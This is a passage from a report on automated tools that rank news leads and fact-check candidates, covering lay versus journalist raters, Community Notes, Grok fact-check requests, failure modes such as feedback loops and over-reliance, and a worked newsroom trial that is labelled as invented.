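Nishal and Diakopoulos conclude that developers who need a lot of training data can use lay ratings as a proxy for journalists' ratings, but that the resulting model should support journalists' judgement, not replace it. The correlations give some support to using lay ratings this way. Two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.30 with each other, while three workers' combined ratings correlated at 0.38 with the average of the two journalists. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the average of two journalists is steadier than either one alone. If two journalists correlate at 0.30, a third who rates in the same way should correlate with their average at 0.30 ÷ √((1 + 0.30) ÷ 2), or 0.37. So three workers together did about as well as one more journalist would have.

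But with only 55 papers, the workers' true correlation with the journalists could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.59, and the journalists' correlation with each other anywhere from 0.04 to 0.52. The workers could therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than a third journalist. Two journalists, whom the researchers found through personal contacts, are also too few to represent the profession. These two judged so differently that another pair might have approved a largely different 15 papers.

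The researchers also used the same 55 papers to decide which questions to drop and to measure the finished model, so the model was partly fitted to its test data. A paper counted as newsworthy if the journalists' average rating was above 3, so one journalist's 5 could outweigh another's 2.

Using lay raters also saves less money than it seems to. The workers earned $1.25 per paper and the journalists $50 an hour, so having three workers rate a paper cost as much as four and a half minutes of a journalist's time. Lay raters are worth using mainly because there are so many of them, while it would be hard to find journalists willing to rate 500 abstracts and explain each score.

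Lay ratings therefore seem good enough to train a tool to do a first sort in a subject that outsiders can follow, provided that journalists read far down the ranked list. They are a poor way to test whether the tool's choices are right, because raters who can't judge novelty or storytelling would barely mark down a tool that ignored both.

### Which posts ordinary users choose to check

Lay people already choose what to fact-check on X, where contributors to Community Notes can write a note on any post. In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) studied the pilot version, called Birdwatch, on what was then Twitter. They compared 11,871 tweets that had notes with a collection of 76,769 professional fact-checks and found 2,208 whose claims professionals had also checked.

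Professional fact-checkers and note writers were both busiest with politics in August 2021, when the Taliban took over Afghanistan. But as the Delta variant of COVID-19 spread in the United States, notes about health increased while professional checks on health fell, possibly because professionals had already dealt with the main claims about masks and vaccines. Professionals usually check a claim once, but note writers may respond each time it appears.

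The timing fits this explanation. Of the 2,208 matched tweets, 2,036 (92%) repeated claims that professionals had checked before the tweet appeared. In 129 cases a note came before the professional check, and on average it came ten times faster. In 26 cases the professional check came after the tweet but before the note, and in 17 the order was unclear. The other 9,663 tweets had no match, either because professionals had not checked the claim or because the search missed the fact-check. ClaimBuster, the early scoring system, gave both groups' claims a median score of about 0.4. Its suggested cut-off is 0.5, so it would have rejected more than half of each group's claims.

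A much-quoted figure seems to show that lay people and professionals hardly overlap at all. Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2023), in *Community Notes vs. Snoping*, compared tweets that had notes with tweets to which somebody had replied with a link to a professional fact-check. Only 581 of 63,592 tweets, or 0.9%, were in both groups. But the people who posted the links were ordinary users as well. Professionals had decided only which claims had a check to link to, so the comparison is mostly between two groups of lay people with different habits:

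| | Tweets with notes | Tweets with links to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Author's average number of followers | 3.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Started a conversation | 86% | 44% |
| Average delay before the note or link | 10.8 days | 4.9 days |
| Described as misleading | 87% | 76% |

The 0.9% figure also counts posts, not claims. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that a note usually answers one post, while a professional article may address a more general claim that many posts repeat. Two people could therefore choose the same claim without ever choosing the same post.

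Other evidence suggests that note writers choose easier and safer targets. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that they often pick claims that professionals have already checked and lower-risk posts such as scams. For *The trust consensus paradox*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, used a language model to classify the subjects of notes on about 27,000 posts. It found that about half concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle.

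That half probably overstates lay people's interest in soft news. X displays a note only after contributors reach a level of agreement that is hard to reach in politics, so a count of successful notes partly measures what people can agree on. A few people can also have a large influence. In the pilot, one contributor wrote notes on 656 tweets, 643 of which had no notes from anyone else, and about 71% of the 656 were on American politics. A tool trained with notes as a proxy label for check-worthiness would reflect these effects as well as the public's judgement.

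### What people doubt

Writing a note takes effort, and asking a question takes seconds. Many X users reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether it is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 and looked at what Grok answered. The results describe three ways of choosing what to check:

| Who chose | Share of verdicts that were "true" |
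|---|---|
| X users who asked Grok about a post | 51.4% |
| Community Notes contributors writing about the same posts | 27.3% |
| Professional fact-checkers at 39 organisations, 1995–2025 | 8.0% |

For Community Notes, the figure is the share of notes saying that the post was not misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 of these notes, which X's rules prevent it from displaying. Of the posts that users questioned, 16% received a note and 3% had one on display. Posts about politics or health received a note about twice as often as posts about sport or the economy. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap with Community Notes, at 7,745 of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about.

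The table compares verdicts from different judges, and the 51.4% depends on Grok's verdicts. Wack and Warren gave a sample of posts to another AI system, Perplexity, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. They also cite a study in which an earlier Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 58% of posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The 51.4% excludes posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer or none. About a quarter of the requests seemed rhetorical, such as those mocking the poster, but excluding them changed the share judged true only slightly, to 53.2%.

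The professional figure omits claims that organisations such as FactCheck.org find well supported and don't publish, but the difference is still large enough to matter. Professional fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods to correct, while the public wants to know whether something doubtful is true. Wisconsin Watch, a professional newsroom that answers readers' questions, is the exception among the 39 organisations, with 73.7% of its checks rated true. A tool trained on published fact-checks learns the professionals' preference, so it may rank much of what readers want checked near the bottom of the list.

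### Lay people and language models on the same claims

For a master's thesis, Xu asked 26 lay people, most of them in South Africa or Britain, to judge whether claims with pictures were worth checking. Each person judged ten claims, with five or six people judging each claim. The claims came with labels from an earlier dataset, which included stories that fact-checkers had covered and plain descriptions of pictures, such as a man walking past a bus stop.

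The raters marked 71% of the items as not worth checking and matched the labels only 56% of the time. They recognised the plain descriptions easily. Their disagreements with the fact-checkers concerned claims that seemed silly:

| Claim that fact-checkers had covered | Raters who thought it worth checking |
|---|---|
| A video shows Muslims being tortured in Burma | 100% |
| A video shows New Zealanders celebrating the end of COVID-19 restrictions | 80% |
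| A video shows Bruce Lee playing table tennis with nunchaku | 20% |
| A photograph shows Nancy Pelosi as "Miss Lube Rack" of 1959 | 17% |
| A video shows Osama bin Laden singing a Lady Gaga song | 0% |

The raters weren't necessarily wrong, since an editor short of staff might also skip the claim about bin Laden's singing. But the raters assumed that everyone else would see the joke, and lay people have no special knowledge of who believes what. Fact-checkers may have seen the claim shared by people who believed it.

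Feelings and pictures also affected the answers. People thought 80% of the items that frightened them were worth checking, but only 12.5% of those they found humorous. In 64% of the cases where they thought an item was worth checking, they said they would have judged it differently without the picture. A developer who shows lay raters only the text that a tool extracted is therefore not measuring their reaction to the whole post.

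In December 2025, Xu put the same questions to five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models checked for anything that might mislead, while people also considered whether it mattered and dismissed what they saw as entertainment. Xu gave the models no definition of check-worthiness, so a detailed prompt might narrow the gap. Until someone shows that it does, developers shouldn't use a language model's scores as evidence of what the audience thinks.

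Lay people are also poorly placed to judge how hard a claim will be to check. Some of Xu's raters rejected claims because they saw no way to verify them, though a fact-checker who can telephone the researcher might have managed it. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, note that fact-checking sites that recruited volunteers reported success only in spotting claims. Their own experiments suggest that volunteers struggle with checking partly because they don't know what to ask. To check the claim that Social Security, the American pension system, was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, someone must establish what Social Security is, who designed it and when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it. Paid online workers were 10% more accurate when they received such questions with answers than when they had only a search engine. The answers account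 for part of the gain, but people who don't know which questions a claim raises can't estimate how long it will take to check.

### Ratings of finished articles

Many studies ask lay people to judge news that somebody has already selected. The results are often encouraging, and a vendor might quote them to support a triage tool. Lab Manager describes one such study, by Jennifer Allen of MIT and colleagues, in which lay people rated stories from only their headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from 10 to 15 people agreed with fact-checkers' judgements as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. But Facebook's algorithms had already flagged all of the roughly 200 stories for scrutiny, so the raters did not choose which stories needed checking.

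Results on accuracy vary. In a study described in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, crowds of randomly chosen or politically balanced people scored below 63% when the researchers combined their answers by simple rules, compared with 72.8% for professionals.

Lay people can also agree with journalists for a reason that won't apply to a triage tool. *Investigating “Who” in the Crowdsourcing of News Credibility* describes lay groups that rated the credibility of 50 articles on climate science. Their ratings were closer to those of journalists than to those of climate scientists, and it took 10 to 15 raters for the averages to settle. In a related paper, *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), the journalists mostly explained their ratings by the publication's reputation, while the scientists used several criteria. Lay people also know the names of publications,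 which may be why their ratings resembled the journalists', but the court filings and spreadsheet rows that a triage tool sorts have no publication name to judge by.

In *SciLens* (Smeros, Castillo and Aberer, 2019), non-experts judged the quality of science articles more accurately when they could see a set of quality indicators. A test that shows raters such indicators therefore measures the indicators as well as the raters.

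Studies of AI-written news are even further from triage. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) gave 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland two short excerpts about Swiss politics. One group read text by journalists at the public broadcaster SRF, another read versions rewritten by ChatGPT, and a third read versions generated by ChatGPT. Before learning which version they had read, the groups gave similar ratings for credibility, readability and expertise. Once told, people who had read AI versions were more willing to continue reading than those who had read the journalists' text, perhaps from curiosity. The groups did not differ in their willingness to read AI-generated news in future.

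The study took place in May 2024, and newer models probably write better. It can't show whether AI chooses stories well, because SRF's editors chose all the stories and the three groups read about the same events. Readers also can't tell when a story they have never heard of has been left out, so they could rate every article in a newspaper highly even if its triage tool had missed the most important document of the year.

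### Which raters suit which question

Ask lay people about their own reactions, and ask journalists whenever the answer depends on something outside the item.

| Question | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Would you read this? Did it surprise you? Do you doubt it? | Lay people from the outlet's own audience |
| Is the summary clear? | Lay people from the outlet's own audience |
| Is it relevant now, and could it affect many people? | Lay raters for a first sort, then journalists |
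| Is it new, and could this newsroom make a story of it? | The journalists who would use the tool |
| Does the claim deserve a check, and how long would one take? | Fact-checkers |
| Does the source support the summary? | A journalist or specialist who opens the source |

The results for science papers support this division. Workers' ratings tracked the journalists' on current relevance and size of impact, which a reader can judge from an abstract and general knowledge of the news. Their ratings diverged on surprise, which the journalists judged by comparing the paper with others the workers had never seen.

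The raters should come from the desk that will use the tool, even if journalists agree with each other so little that their ratings seem no better than lay people's, because a reporter who acts on the tool's list needs it to suit their own readers. Developers should report each rater's agreement with the tool as well as the average. An overall recall of 0.87 would have concealed that the model missed 40% of the good papers for one journalist.

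Lay people's answers are the right standard when a newsroom wants to answer its readers' questions. A fact-checking team that serves people who ask whether a claim is true should test its tool on those requests, even if professionals would have chosen other claims. Similarly, Nishal and Diakopoulos suggest that papers which workers like and journalists reject may show what news audiences want to read. They also warn that following those preferences could make the news more like a tabloid. Editors can weigh that risk only if the developer keeps the two groups' scores separate. A paper that lay raters score 5 and journalists score 1 averages 3, the same as a paper that both groups score 3.

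## How automated selection goes wrong in news production

A tool that does well in tests can still distort a newsroom's choices once staff use it every day. Researchers have measured some of the ways this happens, while others are concerns, often reasonable, that have not been measured.

| Failure | What a newsroom might notice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed items, repeated by retraining | Good stories that rivals found turn up low on the tool's list | Tests have measured misses; the effect of retraining is mostly a fear |
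| Unequal attention | Some languages, places or communities hardly ever appear | Tests show lower accuracy in some languages; a simulation shows unequal benefits |
| Over-reliance | Staff choose whatever is at the top | Journalists worry about it, and studies of other tasks have found it |
| Sameness | Several newsrooms publish the same story at once | One small experiment measured it, and one broadcaster complained of it |
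| Opaque rankings | Nobody can say why an item comes first | Fact-checkers have described it in interviews |
| Manipulation | Sudden, coordinated reports or comments | Known on social platforms; a fear for newsroom tools |

### Items that nobody sees

In 2018 a Duke University project emailed fact-checkers each morning with a list of claims that ClaimBuster had found in CNN transcripts. Once, the software attributed several quotes from Sarah Sanders, then the White House press secretary, to Senator Bernie Sanders. Glenn Kessler, who edited the Washington Post's Fact Checker, clicked through to the transcript and saw the mistake, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *An algorithmic nose for news* (2018). But the project monitored only CNN, so he could not have learned from the email that a politician had made a more important claim on another channel.

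Editors tend to catch a tool's false alarms but not the claims it misses, and retraining the tool on their choices can make those misses permanent. Suppose deserving claims about politics and about health scams are equally common, but a new tool fills its list of 20 with 12 political claims and 8 about scams. Editors with no preference pick half of each, or 6 and 4. If the developer retrains the tool on those ten picks, 60% of the examples concern politics, so editors seem to prefer it, and the next list again has 12 and 8. A tool that ranks strictly by score can do worse. If every political claim now scores slightly higher than every claim about a scam, political claims fill all 20 places.

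Dividing the number of picks by the number of items the editors saw removes this error, because they chose half the items in each case (6 of 12 and 4 of 8). But once scams have dropped off the list, their selection rate can't be calculated. The developer then needs judgements on items from outside the list, such as an audit's sample of rejected items. Counting every item that editors didn't pick as unworthy adds a second error, the same one that unchecked claims cause in training data.

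The closest evidence of such a loop in practice comes from Meta's programme, which paid fact-checkers to label posts on a list that its software helped to fill. *How Fact-Checkers Are Becoming Machine Learners* (Skop and Schjøtt Hansen, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 fact-checkers in eight countries and four months of weekly visits to TjekDet, a Danish fact-checking organisation. The labels became training data for Meta's system. Some fact-checkers marked accurate posts as "true" to train it, because they were told to when they joined or because they assumed it would help.

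Those labels can reduce false alarms, but they can't show what the software missed, because they cover only posts it had already found. Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018) says that fact-checkers could also rate stories that the company had not put on the list. Those ratings would have been the most valuable for training, since they came from people looking elsewhere and could help show what the software missed. Skop and Schjøtt Hansen's study is qualitative and did not measure whether the list narrowed over time.

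### Unequal attention

Claims that circulate in a small community rarely reach the numbers needed to top a list. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, tested whether this leaves minorities less protected. They simulated Twitter because platforms don't disclose enough about their algorithms to study the question directly.

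The simulation used a real network of who follows whom and divided the users into a majority with about 75% of the accounts, a minority, and a small group of experts. One topic mattered more to the majority and another mattered more to the minority. Neumann and Wolczynski give the example of US labour law, with collective bargaining as the first topic and immigrants' work permits as the second. The majority and the minority knew equally little about both.

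Each user had a score, B, for how mistaken they were about a topic, and another, I, for how much the topic affected them. Every post they read changed B:

new B = old B + α × 1/(n + 1) × V × (1 + I)

V is 1 for misinformation, −1 for accurate information and 0 for noise. n is the number of posts the user has read on the topic, and each new post matters less as n grows. α sets the speed of learning. A false post does twice as much damage when I is 1 as when I is 0.

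Halfway through each run, software trained on the first half began choosing claims for fact-checkers. It scored each claim by multiplying its predicted check-worthiness by its predicted audience. When the fact-checkers found a claim false, nobody could post or read it again. The researchers then compared each group's beliefs with those in a run without fact-checking, giving more weight to the topics that affected each user most. They did this ten times, each time with a random 15% of the users, and varied three decisions. In the table, a higher number means fact-checking reduced mistaken beliefs more. Numbers can be compared only between options for the same decision.

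| Decision | Option | Benefit to majority | Benefit to minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims to train on | Most widely shared overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Most widely shared within each group | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Who labels them | Random users | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| | Equal numbers from each group | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | The group that knows the topic best | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
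| What fact-checkers take from the list | Highest scores overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| | Highest scores within each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

The majority benefited more under every option. Taking training claims equally from each group helped both groups, but it helped the majority much more, so the ratio between their benefits got worse. This may have happened because the software still multiplied each score by the expected audience. A newsroom that judged fairness by the ratio alone would reject this change, even though it left both groups better informed.

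The simplest remedy, which was also the clearest, was for fact-checkers to take the top claims from each topic instead of the top claims overall. This raised the minority's benefit by 22%, but the majority's benefit and the average across all users each fell by 17%. An editor therefore has to decide whether equal treatment is worth a lower average benefit.

Neumann and Wolczynski present these figures as a way to rank the options. The figures are not estimates of what happens on a real platform, because the simulated fact-checkers never made mistakes and the software knew every claim's topic without having to work it out. The published formula for labelling also conflicts with the results. Under the formula, the better a user understands a topic, the less likely they are to mark a false claim about it as check-worthy, so the experts should have been the worst labellers, yet they came out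 best. The formula may contain a misprint, but until someone resolves this, the finding about experts is weak support for hiring them.

The wording of the question given to labellers can also favour a majority. Neumann and Wolczynski cite a 2020 study by Firoj Alam and colleagues, who labelled widely shared tweets about COVID-19. The share of tweets that seemed worth checking varied substantially depending on whether the question was about society at large, fact-checkers or vulnerable communities. ClaimBuster's labels are based on what the general public would want to know. A false rumour about work permits might score low on that question but high on one about harm to a particular group.

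A developer can ask people several questions about which claims deserve checking. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) reports how American online workers rated 160 claims on four scales: whether fact-checkers should prioritize the claim, whether it interested the general public, whether it could harm particular demographic groups, and whether it seemed false. The workers gave 1,998 answers on each scale, about 12 per claim, and the researchers also recorded their demographics. With data like these, a developer can see which claims rank higher or lower when the question changes, and whether the answers depend on who is asked.

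The evidence is firmer for languages. Hyben and colleagues' fine-tuned models made roughly twice as many errors on languages absent from their training data. *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022) reports that fact-checkers in Central Europe said Meta's claim list was less relevant for Slavic languages. Some created fake profiles that followed suspicious pages and groups, because Facebook's ordinary recommendations then led them to questionable sources more efficiently than the official tool did.

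Many tools and fact-checkers also look for virality, which puts small languages at a disadvantage even when the software can process them. *The WEIRD Governance of Fact-Checking and the Politics of Content Moderation* (Vinhas and Bastos, 2023) draws on interviews with 37 fact-checking experts in 27 countries and reports that they increasingly put viral content first. If a false claim gets 50,000 views in a language with 2 million speakers, its views equal 2.5% of the speakers. In a language with 90 million speakers, a claim would need 2.25 million views to reach the same share. Ranking by share of speakers instead of total views would treat the two claims alike, although the total is still the right measure when the harm depends on how many people believe the claim.

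### Over-reliance and who decides

Editors who adopt a ranking tool usually say that people still make the decision. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed 209 publications and other records on journalism and AI, and argue that this can be formally true while the real decision is made elsewhere. They divide editorial authority into the right to decide, the standing to have one's judgement accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. They worry that the first two gradually shift to AI systems while responsibility stays with the journalist.

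Editorial authority can shift to automated tools without any policy transferring it. Journalists under deadline pressure accept suggestions that are fluent and sound like their own publication, and rejecting or rewriting a suggestion often takes more effort than starting from nothing. Some authority also passes to the vendors and platforms that supply the models and set most of the terms, which small newsrooms have the least power to refuse.

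The review interprets other people's work rather than reporting new measurements, and it acknowledges that another team might have organised the same material differently. Much of it concerns AI that writes, but two of the findings it cites also apply to sorting. Some journalists adapted their work to suit an algorithm even though they knew it was unreliable. Experts, including journalists, also had fewer new insights when software gave them suggestions at the start, as a ranked list does.

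The review also cites experiments that cast doubt on the common remedy of showing a reason next to each score. In these experiments, explanations made people rely on a system more without helping them tell good recommendations from bad ones. A note that an item "serves the public interest" gives a busy editor nothing to check, unlike a link to the relevant paragraph in the council minutes or a separate score for each factor.

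Journalists can be suspicious of AI and still defer to it. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany in the summer of 2025. The journalists had an average of 19 years' experience. They complained that AI invents information, that it lacks local context and that they have no control over how it reaches its answers. They also said that the journalist whose name is on the article is accountable for the mistakes. Three said they did not trust AI to check facts. Yet one of the three, on seeing software that listed each step it took, said the steps were unnecessary: "I would trust the machine. It is like with a laptop." The same person was among five who warned about relying on AI too much.

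In research that Cifliku and Heuer cite, nine in ten newsroom leaders think generative AI will transform newsrooms, but most of Cifliku and Heuer's own interviewees did not expect it to change their work profoundly. Five described what one of them called an "efficiency trap", in which checking the output doubles the work. Managers who cut staff because they expect savings make the trap worse, because the remaining reporters have less time to check the output and more reason to accept it.

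Local context matters for choosing stories as well as for checking them. One interviewee imagined a suburb with many migrants where a far-right party wins most of the votes. A tool might flag this pattern as suspicious based on correct figures, but the figures couldn't explain why people voted that way. Three interviewees feared that biased systems would present migrants or other groups unfairly, particularly in crime reporting, which could bring these groups too much harmful attention. The study didn't test this fear, because the interviewees watched videos of two prototypes and did not use them.

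Staff may also stop looking at a tool that sends too many alerts. The Duke project sent 15 claims a day, which led to about one additional fact-check a month at the Washington Post, or one for every 300 to 450 claims. Staffan Mälstam of Radio Sweden, who tried a tool that finds patterns in public statistics, thought one solid lead a month might be enough, because turning each one into a story took one or two people a week of work. Newsrooms need to be able to set the number of alerts themselves.

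A newsroom can test whether editors are judging the items or deferring to the tool's ranking by shuffling the top ten for a few days before anyone sees them. If editors keep choosing whatever is first, they are choosing by position.

Sorrentino and colleagues recommend, with reservations, involving journalists in designing the tool. Journalists who only approve or edit the output remain validators. Those who help define the criteria, training data and tests influence what the tool selects for, and the review suggests they are more likely to treat its output as provisional. This work takes time that newsrooms seldom pay for, and consultation can legitimise a decision managers have already made.

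### The same leads everywhere

When many newsrooms use one tool with the same settings, they get the same stories. Newsworthy, an early Swedish system, looked for anomalies and trends in public data on subjects such as house prices and crime. During its pilot, it sent newsrooms 30 to 100 leads per dataset each month. Mälstam told the Columbia Journalism Review that Radio Sweden had to act on them immediately, because another channel or a local newspaper might publish the statistics first. A lead that every newsroom receives is useful only to the fastest one, and rushing leaves less time for reporting that would improve the story.

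In a more recent experiment, reported in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, 16 fact-checkers' picks overlapped more when they used the four sliders than when they used a single score. Each took part in only one session, so the experiment can't show what happens to published news. A researcher could find out by repeating Lee and colleagues' comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact. If two organisations adopted the same tool and their choices then overlapped much more than before, the tool would be the most likely cause.

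Getting the same suggestions as other newsrooms harms reporters more than fact-checkers, because reporters compete for exclusive stories. Fact-checkers lose time when two teams unknowingly check the same claim. The Central European fact-checkers knew of only some of the checks others had published and found coordination difficult. A shared list marking which claims another team had taken would help them divide the work. Identical leads about local matters also do less harm, because a tip about one legislator interests mainly newsrooms in that legislator's district.

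The usual remedy is to let each newsroom choose its sources, criteria and filters, but this helps only if people change the settings, and on social media few do. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), reports that 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, compared with 35% when it was on by default. Journalists have more reason to adjust a tool they use for work, but a vendor that wants variety should still ask each newsroom for its priorities during installation instead of supplying a default.

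### Rankings that users can't inspect

Fact-checkers have complained about Meta's claim list almost since the programme began. Between August 2017 and January 2018, a researcher interviewed eight people in or close to Facebook's partnership with its first American fact-checkers for a report in the Columbia Journalism Review. Facebook had designed the list with virtually no input from the fact-checkers and ranked it by "popularity". One fact-checker said, "We've asked them a hundred ways to Sunday what popularity means."

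The fact-checkers agreed that a story should be popular before they debunked it, but they couldn't tell which stories the list left out, or why. Some were surprised to find no mainstream outlets on the list and nothing from the conspiracy site InfoWars. The list also handled memes, images and video badly. One participant suspected, without proof, that stories likely to earn a lot of advertising money never appeared.

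Facebook published a partial explanation in December 2018. It found stories for the list mainly through machine learning, using signals such as users' feedback and the number of comments expressing disbelief, and fact-checkers chose freely from the list. The company also denied asking them to give priority to false stories about its advertisers. The denial did not address whether Facebook left certain stories off the list, and only someone who could see the rejected stories could rule that out.

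The measurable harm in these accounts is that skilled fact-checkers had to work with a ranking they could neither explain nor correct, though there is no evidence that Facebook hid profitable stories. Skop and Schjøtt Hansen found that some fact-checkers left the programme, while others published checks on claims they had found elsewhere and considered more valuable to society. Not every organisation can leave. *Community Notes* (2025), which still describes the algorithms as proprietary, reports that 7.8% of fact-checking organisations depended almost entirely on Meta's money.

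Meta's test of Community Notes in Latin America covers 16 countries, so the list may disappear in more places. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta's oversight board, which reviews its content decisions, considers notes an insufficient replacement for fact-checking and wants the company to keep both. Ending the fact-checking programme would remove the list without making selection more open, because Meta would still decide which posts its systems show to whom.

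A newsroom buying a tool can avoid ending up in the fact-checkers' position by asking the vendor, before it signs, for a plain definition of each score, access to the items the tool rejected, and notice when the model changes.

### People who learn what the ranking rewards

Any signal that moves an item up or down a list gives someone a reason to fake it. Social media users already report or block content strategically to change what other people see, sometimes in coordinated groups, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Facebook's use of disbelieving comments to help select posts for fact-checkers could be exploited in the same way. A group that disliked an accurate report could fill its comments with doubt, sending fact-checkers to examine it while something worse spread.

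Manipulation is a concern for the tools that newsrooms run themselves, but none of these studies measured it. Someone could push a trivial item up, which would waste time but be noticed when a journalist read it. Keeping an item down would be harder to notice, since it would look like any other miss. A city official who wanted a proposal to escape attention could write it in the vocabulary of routine contracts, which the San Francisco study associated with proposals that the local newspaper ignored. Officials who bury decisions in long agendas already do something similar.

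People can fake negative feedback, but it can predict the quality of content about as well as likes and shares do, and it can help identify coordinated accounts. Discarding every signal that people can fake would therefore lose useful information. A safer design combines several signals that different people control, so that nobody can change an item's ranking much by influencing one of them. The exact weights are best kept from the public but open to the newsroom's staff and an outside auditor.

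### The case for a written ranking

Editors chose claims unevenly long before software did. None of the Central European organisations in *Autonomation, Not Automation* had general guidelines for selecting claims. They estimated a claim's effect on society by intuition, and some gave the author's sympathy for a topic as a reason to choose it. Some preferred to check influencers, while others avoided them because their followers would probably retaliate. Such choices end up in training data. In *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (2020), for example, the software ranked "Unemployment claims have hit a 45-year low" third among the statements in Donald Trump's 2018 State of the Union address, but the dataset marked it as not worth checking.

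An automated ranking is easier to test than an editor's judgment. A newsroom can give a tool the same claim twice, changing only the name of the town, and see whether the score changes. The same test wouldn't work on an editor, who would remember the first version. A newsroom can also change one rule and compare the two lists, as Neumann and Wolczynski did when they took the top claims from each topic. Their comparison gave people figures to debate for how much the minority gained and the majority lost, a trade-off that an editor who favours national politics makes every day without seeing it.

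The argument holds only for newsrooms that can see and change the rules, so it doesn't apply to Meta's list or to any commercial tool whose vendor keeps its criteria secret. It also holds less well for language models than for simple formulas. Anyone can check that a formula gives harm a weight of 0.8, but a prompt that asks a model to consider impact doesn't guarantee that it will. In the Northwestern field test, the model followed that instruction poorly, so a newsroom has to inspect the choices as well as the criteria.

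A shared tool can give dozens of news organisations the same blind spot at once. When a single editor has a blind spot, a colleague may object or another newspaper may run the story. A newsroom that never looks at what the tool rejected also can't see the tool's bias any better than it could see the editor's.

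## Running a trial before adopting a tool

AI companies' benchmarks rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* points out. An editor and two reporters can run their own test in about four weeks.

This example and its figures are invented. A regional news site's fact-checking desk publishes five checks a week. Each morning a reporter, Maya, spends 45 minutes skimming transcripts and politicians' posts and writes down ten candidate claims. A vendor offers a tool that scores 15,000 sentences a day from much the same sources and lists the top ten.

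| Week | What the desk does | Staff time (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down the decision and the costs, and labels old sentences. The tool starts running, but nobody sees its list. | 5 hours |
| 2 | Keeps the tool's list hidden, then compares it blind with Maya's | 7 hours |
| 3 and 4 | Uses the tool and keeps a log | 2 hours |
| End of week 4 | Looks for missed claims and decides | 3 hours |

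If the tool is a bad fit, the desk has lost 17 hours. Partnership on AI's ten-step guide, *AI Adoption for Newsrooms*, argues that such a loss is probably far smaller than what the newsroom would lose by adopting the wrong tool.

### Step 1: write down the decision and the costs

The tool should improve one decision. Here it is which five claims to check each week.

Time saved is the most common measure of success for AI, cited by 42% of newsrooms in FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA's *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (2026). But a tool that hides good claims also saves time, so the desk needs to decide how much reading it would do to avoid a miss. Reading one useless item takes Maya about a minute. The editor decides she would have Maya read 30 useless items to avoid losing one claim that belonged among the week's five. The list is therefore worth reading if at least one item in 30, or 3.3%, belongs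 among the five.

The number of useless items an editor will accept can vary by subject. The questions about harm in Cunliffe-Jones's model help set it, because a false claim that could lead people to stop taking medicine is worse to miss than one about a road budget. The editor might accept 100 useless items to avoid missing the first and 10 to avoid missing the second.

She also decides in advance what result would end the trial, a question that Journalism AI Library's *Evaluation* recommends asking before launch. The desk will keep the tool only if, in two weeks of live use, it leads to at least two published checks that Maya would have missed and requires no more than 15 minutes of reading a day.

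### Step 2: label the same sample separately

"Worth checking" is too vague to measure. USA Today spent months on an AI agent that helps reporters with public records requests, but it kept getting details wrong. According to GXpress' *USA Today's Davis* (2026), the team was able to release it within a week of working out with journalists what a successful request required. Jessica Davis, who leads AI products there, found asking journalists for a thumbs up or down doesn't work. The regional desk therefore asks, "Would you put this claim among this week's five?"

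The editor takes 100 sentences from the month before the trial, half from the tool's daily top ten and half from positions 11 to 30. She removes the scores and shuffles the sentences, and Maya and the second reporter, Tom, answer the question separately.

| Invented result | Tom: yes | Tom: no |
|---|---|---|
| Maya: yes | 5 | 4 |
| Maya: no | 5 | 86 |

Tom and Maya agree on 91 of the 100 sentences, but 86 of those are sentences they both rejected. Between them they chose 14 claims, but agreed on only 5. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48. If the desk scored Tom's choices against Maya's, his precision would be 0.50 and his recall 0.56, so it can't reasonably demand much more of the software.

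Maya and Tom then talk through the nine disagreements. Some are mistakes, and others arise because they want different things, which the editor can settle with a written rule. The editor keeps their original answers, because they show how much two competent people differ before they talk.

Reporters should also be able to answer "unsure". When a New York Times annotator checked pairs of pages from the Epstein documents, 18% of the pairs were too blank or too heavily redacted to judge. *Epstein Files Engine* reports a precision of 0.28 without those pairs. Precision would be 0.21 if they were all counted as wrong and 0.43 if they were all counted as correct.

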